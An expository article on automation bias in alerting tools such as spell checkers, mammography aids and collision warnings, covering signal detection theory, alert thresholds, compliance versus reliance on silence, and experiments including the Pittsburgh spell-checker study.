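# Reliance on automated suggestions, and whether low-stakes experiments predict high-stakes use

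## Alerting tools, their settings and the errors people make with them

An *alerting tool* is software that marks possible problems and leaves the final decision to a person. Spell checkers are the most familiar example. Other tools mark a suspicious patch on an X-ray, a bag at airport security or a car that is approaching the one ahead too fast. People come to rely on these tools, which usually helps them but sometimes leads them to make errors they would not have made alone. For example, a writer types "Go ahead with the complete role-out" instead of "roll-out". The spell checker does not underline "role" because it is also a word. The writer sees no underline and sends the letter.

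The checker could have reacted in two ways. An underline is an alert and only marks a word. A *suggestion* proposes an answer or correction, which the writer may accept, change or reject. Many checkers give both, and a checker can be right to underline a word but propose the wrong replacement.

Whether an underline appears at all depends on a setting. The tool estimates how probable it is that an item is a problem, and marks the item if the estimate exceeds an *alerting threshold*, as Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, describe it. Four things can then happen:

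| | The word is wrong | The word is right |
|---|---|---|
| Underlined | hit | false alarm |
| Not underlined | miss | correct silence |

The same table fits the writer, with "changed" and "left alone" in place of "underlined" and "not underlined". The two tables may differ. In the role-out case the tool's miss became the writer's miss, but a more careful reader would have caught the word anyway. A nervous writer who changes a correct word because of a red line turns the tool's false alarm into their own. The writer's table is the one that matters in the end, and a tool whose own table looks better can make the writer's worse. Gadala and colleagues give the example of a smoke alarm tuned to react to the faintest smoke. It goes off so often that the residents stop listening, and more real fires may go unheeded than with a less sensitive detector.

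People can detect an error without correcting it. For example, a writer might notice that "ellicit" is misspelled and change it to "elicit" when the sentence needed "illicit". Gadala and colleagues count such cases both ways, by detection and by correction, and point out that the difference matters in medicine. In an earlier study of breast X-rays, 13.5% of the decisions to call a patient back were based on features other than those that indicated cancer. Most studies count a doctor as correct for recalling a patient who has cancer, even if the doctor names the wrong breast and a biopsy of it would probably find nothing.

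### Sensitive and specific settings

*Sensitivity* is the share of real problems that the tool marks, or hits divided by the total of hits and misses. *Specificity* is the share of sound items that it leaves unmarked, or correct silences divided by the total of correct silences and false alarms. A low threshold gives a *sensitive setting*, with few misses but many false alarms. A high threshold gives a *specific setting*, with few false alarms but many misses.

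The trade-off is easy to see in the spelling experiment by Gadala and colleagues, who decided in advance which words their simulated checker would mark. Each easy passage they wrote contained 13 misspellings and 25 correctly spelled words that they had chosen as ones the checker might wrongly mark.

| Easy passage | Sensitive setting | Specific setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 13 | 7 |
| Misses | 0 | 6 |
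| False alarms | 9 | 3 |
| Correct silences | 16 | 22 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 54% |
| Specificity | 64% | 88% |

The tool makes nine mistakes at either setting: nine false alarms at one, and three false alarms and six misses at the other. Which is better depends on what the writer then does with them. The percentages also depend on what counts as an item. A passage was about 650 words long, and if every word counts, specificity is above 98% at both settings, even though the underlines are the same.

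*Prevalence*, the share of items that really are problems, matters just as much to the person reading the alerts. Gadala's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias* (2017), borrows an example from earlier research on warning systems. Suppose 100 of 100,000 items are real problems, and a tool has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 99%. The tool marks 99 of the problems, but it also marks 1% of the 99,900 sound items, which makes 999 false alarms. Only about one alert in eleven is right. By comparison, 13 of the spell checker's 22 underlines were right in the easy passages at the sensitive setting. Someone who uses the first tool for a month will learn to dismiss its alerts, with good reason, even though its sensitivity and specificity are far better than the spell checker's. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, gives a rule for choosing the threshold from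 the prevalence and the harm each kind of error does, but the rule assumes that the tool makes the decision by itself.

### Who chooses the setting

A *pre-configured tool* is one whose threshold and display were chosen by a vendor or an organisation rather than by the person using it. Many tools are designed on the assumption that a single ideal threshold exists, which the vendor builds in. Others can be adjusted. Gadala and colleagues mention patient monitors with adjustable alarms, and a product from the breast-imaging company Hologic that allows nine combinations of sensitivity and false-alarm rate. But if a hospital picks one of the nine and installs it on every workstation, the tool is still pre-configured for the radiologist.

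The vendor, the organisation or the user could choose an alerting tool's settings, and none of them is clearly the best judge. Vendors sell some adjustable tools without guidance on how to adjust them, and an organisation that leaves the choice to its staff also shifts part of the blame to them when something goes wrong.

Organisations set the alert threshold and also write the rules of use, some of which set in advance how far people may depart from the tool. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) cites two contrasting examples. Airlines' collision-avoidance systems come with strict instructions for pilots to treat every message as genuine. In the breast-screening procedure that the same researchers studied, a doctor who had already decided to recall a patient was not supposed to reverse that decision after seeing the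 computer's marks.

### Following alerts and trusting silence

*Reliance*, in the broad sense, means basing one's actions wholly or partly on a tool's output. It takes two forms, and the same person can show one without the other. *Compliance* is acting on an alert or suggestion when one appears. *Reliance on silence* is taking the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer drew this distinction in 2004 and called the second form "reliance"; the longer name avoids confusion with the broad sense. Alberdi and colleagues connect his terms with two older ones from aviation research. Undue compliance leads to errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong alert. Undue reliance on silence leads to errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came, as in the role-out letter.

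It is plausible, but far from settled, that a missing alert is more dangerous than a false one. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a review for clinicians, says doctors are reportedly most inclined to stop looking when a machine advises that a case is normal. An explicit all-clear differs somewhat from a missing alert, however. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* provides closer evidence. When prescribing software failed to raise alerts, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than in a control condition without the software. When the software was wrong, omissions also outnumbered commissions by 13.5% overall, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the three task conditions.

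Some errors fit neither form. Alberdi and colleagues describe a radiologist who sees a cluster of obviously false marks on an X-ray, concludes that the marks mean nothing, and dismisses the one in the middle that sits on a tumour. The tool may have caused this miss, even though the radiologist neither followed its marks nor took the absence of a mark to mean that nothing was there.

*Overreliance* means following the tool when it is wrong. One can identify it only in hindsight, case by case, and it does not by itself show that the user acted foolishly. A person who always follows a tool that is right 99 times in 100 overrelies once, but following it may still be the best policy available. Alberdi and colleagues similarly argue that cutting a search short where the tool has marked nothing can be rational if the user has learned from experience that unmarked areas are nearly always clean and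 does not have time to examine everything.

Researchers do not agree on how much reliance is right. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024) finds that they use "appropriate reliance" for quite different measurements. In some experiments it means agreeing with an AI when it is correct and disagreeing when it is not. Others measure whether people report more trust when the model is correct, or whether they bet on the better forecaster, human or machine, for a future task. A person could pass one of these tests and fail another, so two studies that both report poor reliance may not have found the same thing.

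### Two meanings of "automation bias"

The term *automation bias* came out of studies of pilots in the 1990s and has been ambiguous from early on. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues that many authors still repeat. It covers both the tendency to use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking" and the errors of omission and commission that result. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, use the term for a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contrary information. Gadala uses it for decision errors that people would not make without the tool, whatever the cause.

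Here the term has Gadala's sense. The main argument for it is that defining the term by a cause assumes in advance why the errors happen and how to prevent them. If every such error comes from excessive trust or "complacency", then the remedy is to train people to be more vigilant, and the fault is largely theirs. Alberdi and colleagues list other causes of the same error. Checking many false alarms uses up the time needed for a full search. Users of a helpful tool may also start to demand stronger evidence before they act on anything it has left unmarked, because they know they cannot act on everything. Neither cause requires trust in the tool, and in their breast-screening work the researchers found the errors alongside doctors' openly stated mistrust.

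Newer evidence also suggests that people rely on automated suggestions for more than one reason. Bengio and colleagues report a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions if they had a favourable attitude to AI or if a correction took extra effort, so both trust and a wish to save effort seem to play a part.

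Gadala's sense of automation bias depends on what would have happened without the tool, which nobody can observe for a single person on a single occasion. The writer of the role-out letter might also have overlooked the word on a typewriter, in which case the letter shows overreliance at most, and not automation bias. Testing for automation bias in this sense requires comparing people who have the tool with people who do not, as a Pittsburgh experiment did for spell checkers, or comparing the same people with and without it.

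### Three meanings of "low-stakes"

*Stakes* are what the person deciding, or anyone else, stands to lose from a wrong decision. Calling an experiment "low-stakes" can mean that the task is trivial, so errors in it seldom hurt anyone wherever they happen; that the participant loses nothing by erring; or that someone else will catch the error before it does harm. Experiments that are low-stakes in one sense but not another are more common than the single term implies.

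| Situation | Is the task serious? | Does the person pay for an error? | What stands between the error and any harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer edits a passage in a spelling experiment | No | Hardly | The text goes nowhere |
| Applicant writes a letter for a job | No | Yes | Often nothing |
| Radiologist reads old X-rays for a study | Yes | No | No patient's care depends on the answer |
| Radiologist reads in a screening programme with two readers | Yes | Yes | A second reader |

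Studies in which radiologists read old X-rays are high-stakes only in the seriousness of the task, even though they use real experts and real images. In the other two senses, the job applicant faces higher stakes. The prescribing experiment is similarly mixed. The errors that participants missed ranged in severity up to potentially lethal, but they occurred in experimental scenarios.

A safeguard may also catch only one kind of error. In *double reading*, two radiologists examine the same breast X-ray. Under the simplest rule, which Gadala used in her simulations, the clinic recalls the patient if either radiologist asks for it. A colleague can then catch what a reader misses but can't stop a reader's false alarm, so the patient comes back for tests she did not need. For the individual reader, a miss therefore has less serious consequences than it would if they read alone, while the consequences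 of a false alarm are unchanged.

### Why researchers use spelling, and what they hope to learn

Spell checking is low-stakes in nearly every sense, including the cost of studying it, and that is a large part of its appeal as a test bed. Gadala and colleagues recruited 47 people, most of them students, with emails and posters around their university. Each received an £8 voucher, and those who produced correct text entered a draw for £50, so payments to participants totalled £426. An equivalent study in radiology needs dozens of specialists and a stock of images with confirmed diagnoses. Gadala says in her thesis that she hoped choosing a non-critical field would encourage others to run studies with minimal resources before moving on to more critical ones.

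Researchers also know the right answers, because a dictionary and the context settle whether a word is correct. They can grade words by difficulty and measure each participant's spelling separately. Gadala and colleagues measured it by dictating thirty words. Most importantly, researchers can control the tool's mistakes. Gadala and colleagues used a simulated checker, so they could move six errors from one column to the other and keep everything else the same. No hospital could let anyone do that to a working cancer detector as an experiment.

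All this leaves open whether a finding from one task or setting holds in another. This is called *transfer*, and a finding may transfer in some respects but not others. A spelling experiment might correctly show that a certain kind of error exists, but give the wrong estimate of its size or mislead a hospital about which threshold to choose. A 2024 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*, argues that experimenters are often too optimistic about applying results from artificial experiments to the real world. One reason it gives is that participants fill in whatever the instructions leave out, each in their own way, and may solve a different problem from the one the researcher intended.

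Gadala and colleagues told participants in the spelling task to correct as many errors as they could before time ran out. The instructions did not include a penalty for changing a correctly spelled word, and the prize draw only implied one, so each participant had to decide how much that mistake mattered. A screening radiologist needs a clearer standard, because a programme that recalls too many healthy women soon has no capacity left for those who are ill.

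## What theory predicts about thresholds and reliance

Signal detection theory gives a formula for how far prevalence and the harm done by each kind of error should move a threshold. The formula extends fairly easily from a tool working alone to a tool working with a person.

The theory dates from the 1940s. Hanover College's online tutorial *Signal Detection Theory* uses the example of a wartime radar operator, who had to decide whether a faint spot on the screen was an aircraft or noise. Aircraft produced stronger spots on average, but some aircraft spots were faint and some noise was strong, so no cutoff in strength could separate the two perfectly.

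Two numbers describe such an observer. The first is the cutoff, and the second, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well they can tell the two cases apart. It is the distance between the average evidence from real problems and the average evidence from noise, in standard deviations. Moving an alerting threshold changes only the cutoff, so it can't improve sensitivity and specificity at once. That takes a tool with a higher d′. For example, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a d′ of about 2.6. Its maker could reset it to catch 95% of problems, but specificity would then fall to about 82%.

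The measures in signal detection theory work for a person, a machine or the two together, which Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, count among the theory's advantages. They also point out that the theory sorts every item into either signal or noise. That suits spelling well but collision warnings less well, since the car ahead can be dangerous to any degree.

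### Where the cutoff should be

Strength of evidence here means a *likelihood ratio*: how many times more often evidence like this comes from a real problem than from a sound item. The best rule is to mark an item when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the prevalence. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give a fuller version that also counts the value of correct decisions. The short version treats those as free.

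The first factor is the odds that an item is sound before anyone looks at it. If one item in five is a problem, those odds are four to one, so the evidence must be four times as likely to come from a problem as from a sound item to make the two equally probable. The second factor is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss does four times as much harm as a false alarm, this factor is 1/4, and marking an item is worthwhile once the odds of a problem reach one to four. The cutoff is then 4 × 1/4 = 1, and the observer should mark any item that looks even slightly more typical of a problem than of a sound item. With the same harms but a prevalence of 0.6%, the cutoff is about 41.

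The two costs affect the best cutoff only through their ratio, so it stays the same if both become a thousand times larger. A low-stakes experiment and a hospital can therefore have the same best cutoff if their prevalence and cost ratio match, which can't be assumed. Higher stakes may also make people look more carefully, but in this theory that changes their d′, not their best cutoff.

### What an alert and a silence are worth

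A person using the tool looks at the item and also sees whether the tool has marked it. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes the rational response. The user replaces the prevalence in the formula with the probability of a problem given that the tool did or did not mark the item. This gives a lower cutoff for marked items and a higher one for unmarked items.

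A tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity marks 90% of real problems and 10% of sound items. An alert is therefore nine times as likely on a real problem as on a sound item, so the user needs one-ninth as much evidence from their own inspection to judge an item a problem. The tool leaves 10% of real problems and 90% of sound items unmarked, so without an alert the user needs nine times as much evidence. A writer whose cutoff was 1 should lower it to 1/9 for words the tool underlines and raise it to 9 for the rest.

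Some reliance on the checker's silence is therefore rational, even though it will cause some errors. Suppose a misspelled word looks three times as typical of an error as of a correct word. Working alone, the writer would change it because the cutoff is 1. When the checker doesn't flag it, the cutoff rises to 9 and the writer leaves it. This is automation bias, although the writer has followed the best available policy. To show that people relied too much, a researcher must establish that such errors outweighed the tool's benefits, or that users shifted their cutoffs further than the tool's accuracy justified.

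The two shifts can differ in size. Meyer and Kuchar give the example of a much weaker tool, whose figures imply that it flags about 79% of problems and 42% of sound items. An alert from this tool lowers the evidence needed by a factor of only 1.9, while its silence raises it by a factor of 2.7. Sensitive settings generally make alerts weak evidence and silence strong evidence, and specific settings do the reverse.

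Meyer and Kuchar note that the gap between the two cutoffs depends only on the tool, not on the user's skill or the costs. In principle, a novice and an expert should shift their cutoffs by the same factor. The tool will still change more of the novice's decisions, because a novice's own evidence is seldom strong enough to outweigh an alert.

### One tool at two prevalences

The same tool checks two batches of 1,000 items, one with 200 real problems and the other with only six. The fractions in the second column are averages over many such batches. The last three rows are again based on the assumption that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm.

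| | 20% prevalence | 0.6% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 180 | 5.4 |
| Misses | 20 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 80 | 99.4 |
| Correct silences | 720 | 894.6 |
| Alerts that are right | 69% | 5% |
| Silences that are right | 97.3% | 99.9% |
| Evidence needed without the tool | 1 | 41 |
| Evidence needed after an alert | 1/9 | 4.6 |
| Evidence needed after silence | 9 | 373 |

At 20% prevalence, the user should act on an alert unless their own inspection points fairly strongly the other way. At 0.6%, they should dismiss it unless their own inspection supports it by at least 4.6 to one. Both users behave rationally with the same tool, but one complies with most alerts and the other rejects most. A buyer cannot predict which will happen from the vendor's figures for sensitivity and specificity.

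However, acting on every alert can be right even when most are false. At 0.6% prevalence, with 95 alerts in 100 false, it makes sense if a miss does more than about 18 times as much harm as a false alarm. This is roughly why people leave a building when the fire alarm rings.

### When tool and user fail on the same items

All these figures assume that the tool and the user err independently. This means the problems the tool misses are no harder for the user to spot than those it catches, and the sound items it marks look no more suspicious to the user than other sound items. Meyer and Kuchar list this as a simplifying assumption and say that in practice people and tools often work from correlated information, which lowers the benefit of combining them.

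The assumption that the tool and the user err independently matters a great deal. Suppose that each catches 180 of the 200 problems when working alone. If their errors are independent, two problems escape both. But suppose that 160 of the problems are easy, so neither ever misses one, and the other 40 are hard, so each independently catches half of them. Each still catches 180, but ten problems now escape both, five times as many, even before the user starts to take the absence of a flag as a sign that there is no problem.

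Relying on the tool's silence then adds to the damage. This tool stays silent on half of the hard problems. If it also stays silent on 90% of the sound items that look equally hard, its silence on a hard-looking item should raise the user's cutoff by a factor of only 1.8. A user who knows only the tool's average record will raise it ninefold. In the role-out letter, an extreme case, the missing underline was no evidence either way, however reliable the checker was on other words.

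If a tool reacts to the same smudge that made a radiologist suspicious, its alert adds little new evidence, and a radiologist who gives it full weight counts the same evidence twice.

Gadala and colleagues infer that a tool's misses can harm skilled users more than less skilled ones, and they cite some support from breast screening. A skilled user can notice a hard item, hesitate, and then dismiss it because the tool did not flag it. A less skilled user would have missed the item even without the tool.

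### How much the pair can gain

Even when errors are independent, combining a tool and a user brings only modest gains. Meyer and Kuchar computed the highest d′ that the two could reach together. If each has a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. When problems and sound items are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, that means being right about 74% of the time instead of 69%. A tool with a d′ of 0.5 lifts the same user only to about 1.08. A user with a d′ of 1 adds little to a tool with a d′ of 2, raising the pair to only 2.06. Some of the possible gain is lost because the tool gives only a yes or a no. If it gave its full estimate, two equal partners with a d′ of 1 could reach 1.41.

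These are upper limits, reached only by users who give the tool exactly the right weight. Meyer and Kuchar also varied that weight. A user who gives a weak tool too much weight can do worse than they would alone, whereas ignoring it barely lowers performance. A user who overrules a strong tool too often makes the pair perform worse than the tool would alone.

People usually adjust their cutoff too little, a pattern psychologists call "sluggish beta" after the symbol for the cutoff. Meyer and Kuchar trace it through decades of experiments on tasks such as factory inspection and reading dental X-rays. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) likewise reports that, in earlier work on automated aids, users shifted their cutoff in the right direction but not far enough. Douer and Meyer found that participants who were poor at a classification task made too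 little use of a system that was much better at it.

With worthless tools, people err the other way and rely on them too much. Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) reports that people used warnings poorly whether or not the warnings were valid. In simulated production tasks of this kind, participants decided whether to produce with the help of a red or green light, and they kept responding to the light even when it was unrelated to the state of the system. A 1974 experiment that Meyer and Kuchar describe suggests an exception for good tools. People listened for a faint sound with the help of a visual cue. When the cue was highly valid, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound, although the sound alone was still the better guide.

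This evidence does not fit well with the usual worry about overreliance. In most of these experiments, people with a useful tool would have done better to follow it more. But the tasks were simple, with only a few things for participants to weigh, and the researchers knew precisely how good the tool was.

### The best threshold for the tool alone

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) examined the choice of threshold for tools whose alerts an operator investigates, in automated factories, airliner flight decks and power-station control rooms. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the tool alone the best balance between hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods modelled the tool and the operator as two noisy channels with partly correlated errors, and concluded that this threshold does not give the best results for the two together.

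Suppose, for example, that 20 of 1,000 items are real problems and that a miss does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm. The designer can set the tool to 95% sensitivity and 82% specificity, or to 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The operator has time to investigate 100 alerts, choosing at random if there are more, and always judges the investigated items correctly.

| | Sensitive setting | Specific setting |
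|---|---|---|
| Problems the tool marks | 19 | about 16 |
| False alarms | about 176 | 49 |
| Cost if the tool decides alone | about 276 | about 409 |
| Alerts the operator investigates | 100 of about 195 | all of about 65 |
| Problems the operator finds | about 10 | about 16 |

The tool clearly performs better alone at the sensitive setting, but the tool and operator together clearly perform worse because the operator runs out of time. Neither distrust of the tool nor complacency plays a part in this example.

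People who have heard many false alarms, such as those from an oversensitive smoke alarm, respond to later alerts more slowly or stop responding. Researchers call this the *"cry wolf" effect*. Some of it is the rational adjustment to prevalence described above. This becomes harmful when users discount alerts more than the tool's record justifies, for instance by silencing all of them. Meyer and Kuchar note that extra information always helps a person who gives it the right weight, so a perfectly rational user with unlimited time would never do worse for having a tool that raises many false alarms.

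Sorkin and Woods expected large gains from fitting the threshold to the operator's workload, but it is not always clear from theory which way to move it. Gadala and colleagues illustrate this with a collision warning for drivers. One designer might give novices the sensitive setting because they overlook dangers, and experts the specific setting because they would tire of false alarms. Another might do the opposite, reasoning that experts easily ignore false alarms while novices brake hard at them. Researchers have documented the effects behind both arguments. Which effect is stronger depends on factors such as how often hard-to-see obstacles appear, and might even change between dry and wet roads.

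### Do false alarms and misses have separate effects?

A lower threshold produces fewer misses but more false alarms, so a designer needs to know how each affects the user's behaviour. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, worked out how a rational user would respond. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, spell out the prediction that compliance with alerts should depend only on the share of alerts that are right, and reliance on silence should depend only on the share of silences that are right. For example, a driver deciding whether to brake at a collision warning needs to know how often such warnings are genuine, not how often the system fails to warn.

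If people behaved like this, false alarms would mainly reduce compliance and misses would mainly reduce reliance on silence. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the idea with 32 students. Each used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge for failures. Reading the gauge took mental arithmetic. The main session had 80 half-minute trials, half of them with a failure. One group had no aid, another had a perfect one, and the other two each had an aid that was right on 60% of trials. One of these imperfect aids caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, while the other raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

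| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that were right | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Silences that were right | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Seconds to respond when the alert was genuine (same trials for the group without an aid) | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Students' d′ for failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Misses had no visible effect on compliance. Students whose aid missed most failures still responded at once when it did sound. Students whose aid gave false alarms still agreed with 93% of the genuine alerts, apparently after checking the gauge, but the false alarms slowed their responses so much that they were slower than students with no aid.

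Students whose aid raised false alarms had no reason to check the gauge until the aid sounded, because it never missed an event. Surprisingly, they tracked the target significantly worse than students with a perfect aid, even on trials without an alarm, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. False alarms had reduced both their compliance with alarms and their reliance on silence.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had already compared two such 60% reliable aids in a drone simulator while recording where people looked (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*). According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms in that study made people look more at the system gauges and less at their other tasks, although the data were too weak for a firm conclusion.

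These aids made only one kind of error, which is arguably unrealistic, so Wiczorek and colleagues gave 60 students cues that could both miss threats and raise false alarms. After a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat", the students had two seconds to find a 3 in a blurred grid of digits. Lowering the accuracy of green cues from 95% to 75% did not change compliance with red cues. But when red cues were right only 75% of the time, students stopped relying on the green ones, even though those were right nine times in ten. The same imbalance therefore appeared with aids that made both kinds of error, although these aids gave an explicit all-clear where the earlier ones gave no signal.

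Nobody has satisfactorily explained why false alarms also make people rely less on a tool's silence. False alarms may be easier to notice than misses and so damage trust in the whole tool. But Wiczorek and colleagues told students after every trial whether they had been right, which made both kinds of error equally visible. They suggest that people may fear a miss more than a false alarm and so stop relying on silence at the first sign of any weakness. Dixon and colleagues consider another possibility, that their students looked at the gauge during silence to judge the next alarm faster. Such checking would reflect distrust of alerts rather than of silence, and it would be hard to distinguish the two in the experiment. Dixon and colleagues doubted this explanation because the students took longer to decide.

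Other results are mixed. In Stephen Rice's 2009 experiment, people searched aerial photographs for weapons, and false alarms and misses each reduced both compliance and reliance, though unequally. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes a cockpit experiment in which more false alerts lowered pilots' compliance but improved their performance on a concurrent task. This result is closer to the original prediction, since a more sensitive system misses less and so lets people attend to other things.

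The evidence against complete separation is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that misses do not affect compliance is weaker. Dixon and colleagues had only seven or eight students in each group, too few to rule out a modest effect, and they acknowledge that their results do not exclude a single process behind both responses. Half of the trials in their experiment, and in the one by Wiczorek and colleagues, contained a real problem. At that prevalence, 90% of the alerts from a tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity would be right, so neither experiment shows how people treat alerts when 95 in 100 are false.

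## Experiments with spelling checkers and other everyday suggestions

The students in the gauge and digit-grid experiments used an aid that was new to them and learned about its errors in the laboratory. Writers have used spelling checkers for years, and some are much better than others at judging whether an underlined word is wrong. The best-known experiment with spelling checkers was designed to show that they mislead weaker writers.

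### The Pittsburgh letter

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh asked 65 students to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The version of the letter that the researchers published in 2005 contained five errors that Word marked, five that it left unmarked, and five correct passages that it marked anyway. According to CBS News' *Spell-Check Crutch Curtails Correctness*, in one sentence about a job candidate called Bales, Word treated "Bales" as a plural and wrongly suggested changing "has" to "have", but did not mark "similar rolls", which should have been "roles".

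The researchers counted the errors of each kind that remained after each student had finished. In the correct passages, an error was a change that made the text wrong. The researchers also used students' verbal scores on a standard admissions test to divide the undergraduates and the graduates at the median, which gave 33 stronger and 32 weaker writers.

The researchers correctly expected weaker writers to gain most from correct underlines. They also expected weaker writers to be the only ones misled by false alarms and to lose most from errors the checker missed, but neither prediction was right.

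| | Checker off | Checker on |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that Word marks | Stronger writers leave far fewer than weaker ones | Both groups leave fewer, and the gap between them closes |
| Correct passages that Word marks | Both groups spoil about equally many | Both groups spoil more |
| Errors that Word does not mark | Stronger writers leave far fewer than weaker ones | Stronger writers leave about twice as many as without the checker, and do no better than weaker ones |

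With false alarms, the only factor that made a significant difference was whether the checker was on, so higher verbal ability gave no protection. Accepting a wrong suggestion can also lead to a second change that hides the error. In the researchers' example, Word proposed "regressions" for "regression" in "Multiple regression was run". A writer who accepts this then sees a line under "was" and changes it to "were". The sentence is now grammatical and has no underlines, but its meaning has changed.

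The letter was a severe test because Word missed half of the real errors in it, and half of Word's marks were wrong. A letter full of ordinary typing slips would contain many more errors that the checker catches, and a writer who behaved in the same way could benefit considerably from the checker. The experiment therefore shows how a checker changes the way writers handle each kind of item, but whether it makes letters better or worse overall depends on how many items of each kind they contain. The errors Word missed were ordinary ones, though. In a separate test on the twenty most common grammar errors, Word 2003 found only six, and it proposed the wrong correction for two of those.

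Press reports from 2003 gave other figures from this research, which still circulate but cover only the 33 undergraduates. CBS News reported that stronger writers averaged 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while weaker writers averaged 12.3 without it and 17 with it. With four groups, each average comes from about eight students. The figures also combine all types of error, and two of them exceed the fifteen test items in the published experiment, so the press count must have included errors beyond those items. These figures can't replace the results from all 65 students.

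Dennis Galletta, one of the researchers, told CBS News that "the experts performed just like the novices." In the full results, this was true of the errors that Word left unmarked. When Word correctly marked an error, the novices did as well as the experts.

### Why the stronger writers lost more

The Pittsburgh researchers attribute the loss to misplaced credibility and saved effort. They argue that people think of computers as expert and trustworthy, and that hunting for hidden errors is tiring, so people welcome a page without underlines as an excuse to stop reading closely. They cite earlier research in which error rates as high as 30% did not destroy drivers' trust in a car navigation system. But they measured neither trust nor effort. Their evidence is the errors left in the letter, and they proposed the explanation after a result they had not expected.

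Alberdi and colleagues explain losses of this kind by saying that people who doubt something dismiss the doubt when the tool doesn't flag a problem. A strong writer may hesitate over "similar rolls" but leave it because the checker hasn't underlined it, while a weaker writer would miss the error even without the checker.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a checker misses five errors, and a stronger writer is sure about one, has doubts about two and does not notice the other two. Without the checker, the writer corrects the three that looked wrong and leaves two. With the checker on, the writer assumes that the two doubtful passages are correct because they are unmarked, and leaves four errors. A weaker writer who is sure about one error and does not notice the rest leaves four either way. The stronger writer now does no better than the weaker one,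 which is the Pittsburgh pattern, even though neither has become lazy or read less carefully.

The two explanations make different predictions. If stronger writers skim the unmarked text, they should spend less time on lines without underlines and miss even errors they would normally be certain about. If they instead take the lack of an underline as reassurance when they doubt a word, their accuracy should fall on words they find difficult. The Pittsburgh article reports neither reading times nor how hard the students found each word. The researchers also used a real product and could not vary its threshold. Gadala and colleagues later did this with a simulated checker.

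The account by Alberdi and colleagues fits the evidence better so far, at least for misses. It implies that stronger writers had more to lose from using the checker, and it fits a similar pattern among readers of mammograms. The Pittsburgh researchers had expected the reverse. The false alarms are harder to explain by doubt alone, since stronger writers should have been better at seeing that a marked passage was fine. But the two groups did equally well on those passages without the checker, so verbal ability may have helped little there.

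It matters which explanation is right, because the remedies differ. The Pittsburgh researchers half-seriously discuss a warning label telling users not to trust the software too much. That would do little for a writer who already reads carefully but doesn't know how to interpret a missing underline. A more useful notice would list the kinds of error the checker cannot detect, such as confusions between words that sound alike. The writer would then know that the lack of an underline under "rolls" doesn't mean the word is correct.

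### Good and poor spellers

*But spell checker always corrects witch words eye misspelled* compares good and poor spellers among 64 college students. The students corrected the spelling in a ready-made story and wrote their own story from a picture, with or without a checker. In the ready-made story, poor spellers gained more from the checker than good spellers did, much as the weaker writers in Pittsburgh gained more from correct underlines.

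In their own stories, both groups made fewer spelling errors with the checker, but no fewer errors with homophones, words that sound alike. The Pittsburgh checker seemed to do harm with homophones, and the difference between the tasks may explain why. A proofreader who sees "rolls" in someone else's text may hesitate, then accept the word because the checker hasn't flagged it, whereas an author who has just typed the word has usually already decided that it is right.

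Poor spellers were also more likely than good ones to say that they put less effort into spelling when they had a checker. This is direct, though self-reported, evidence of saved effort. It counts against the Pittsburgh researchers' suspicion that stronger writers were leaving the work to the software, although good spellers may have had less effort to save.

A more recent study tested people after taking the checker away. Wei and Nishimoto (2026), in *Differences in Individual Metacognitive Awareness Make Cognitive Offloading Tools a Double-Edged Sword*, analysed results from 88 native English speakers recruited on Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each listened to fifty sentences and typed the missing word in each, without a checker. The program then underlined the wrong answers in red, and participants could click on an underlined word to see the correct spelling.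 About five minutes later they took the same test again, also without a checker.

The researchers asked participants whether they used spell-checking tools in their daily work or studies. They also gave each person an awareness score, which was the share of first-test errors that the person clicked on and then spelled correctly in the second test.

| Average errors in the second test, out of 50 | Say they use a checker | Say they don't |
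|---|---|---|
| High awareness | 1.70 | 1.04 |
| Low awareness | 7.74 | 3.00 |

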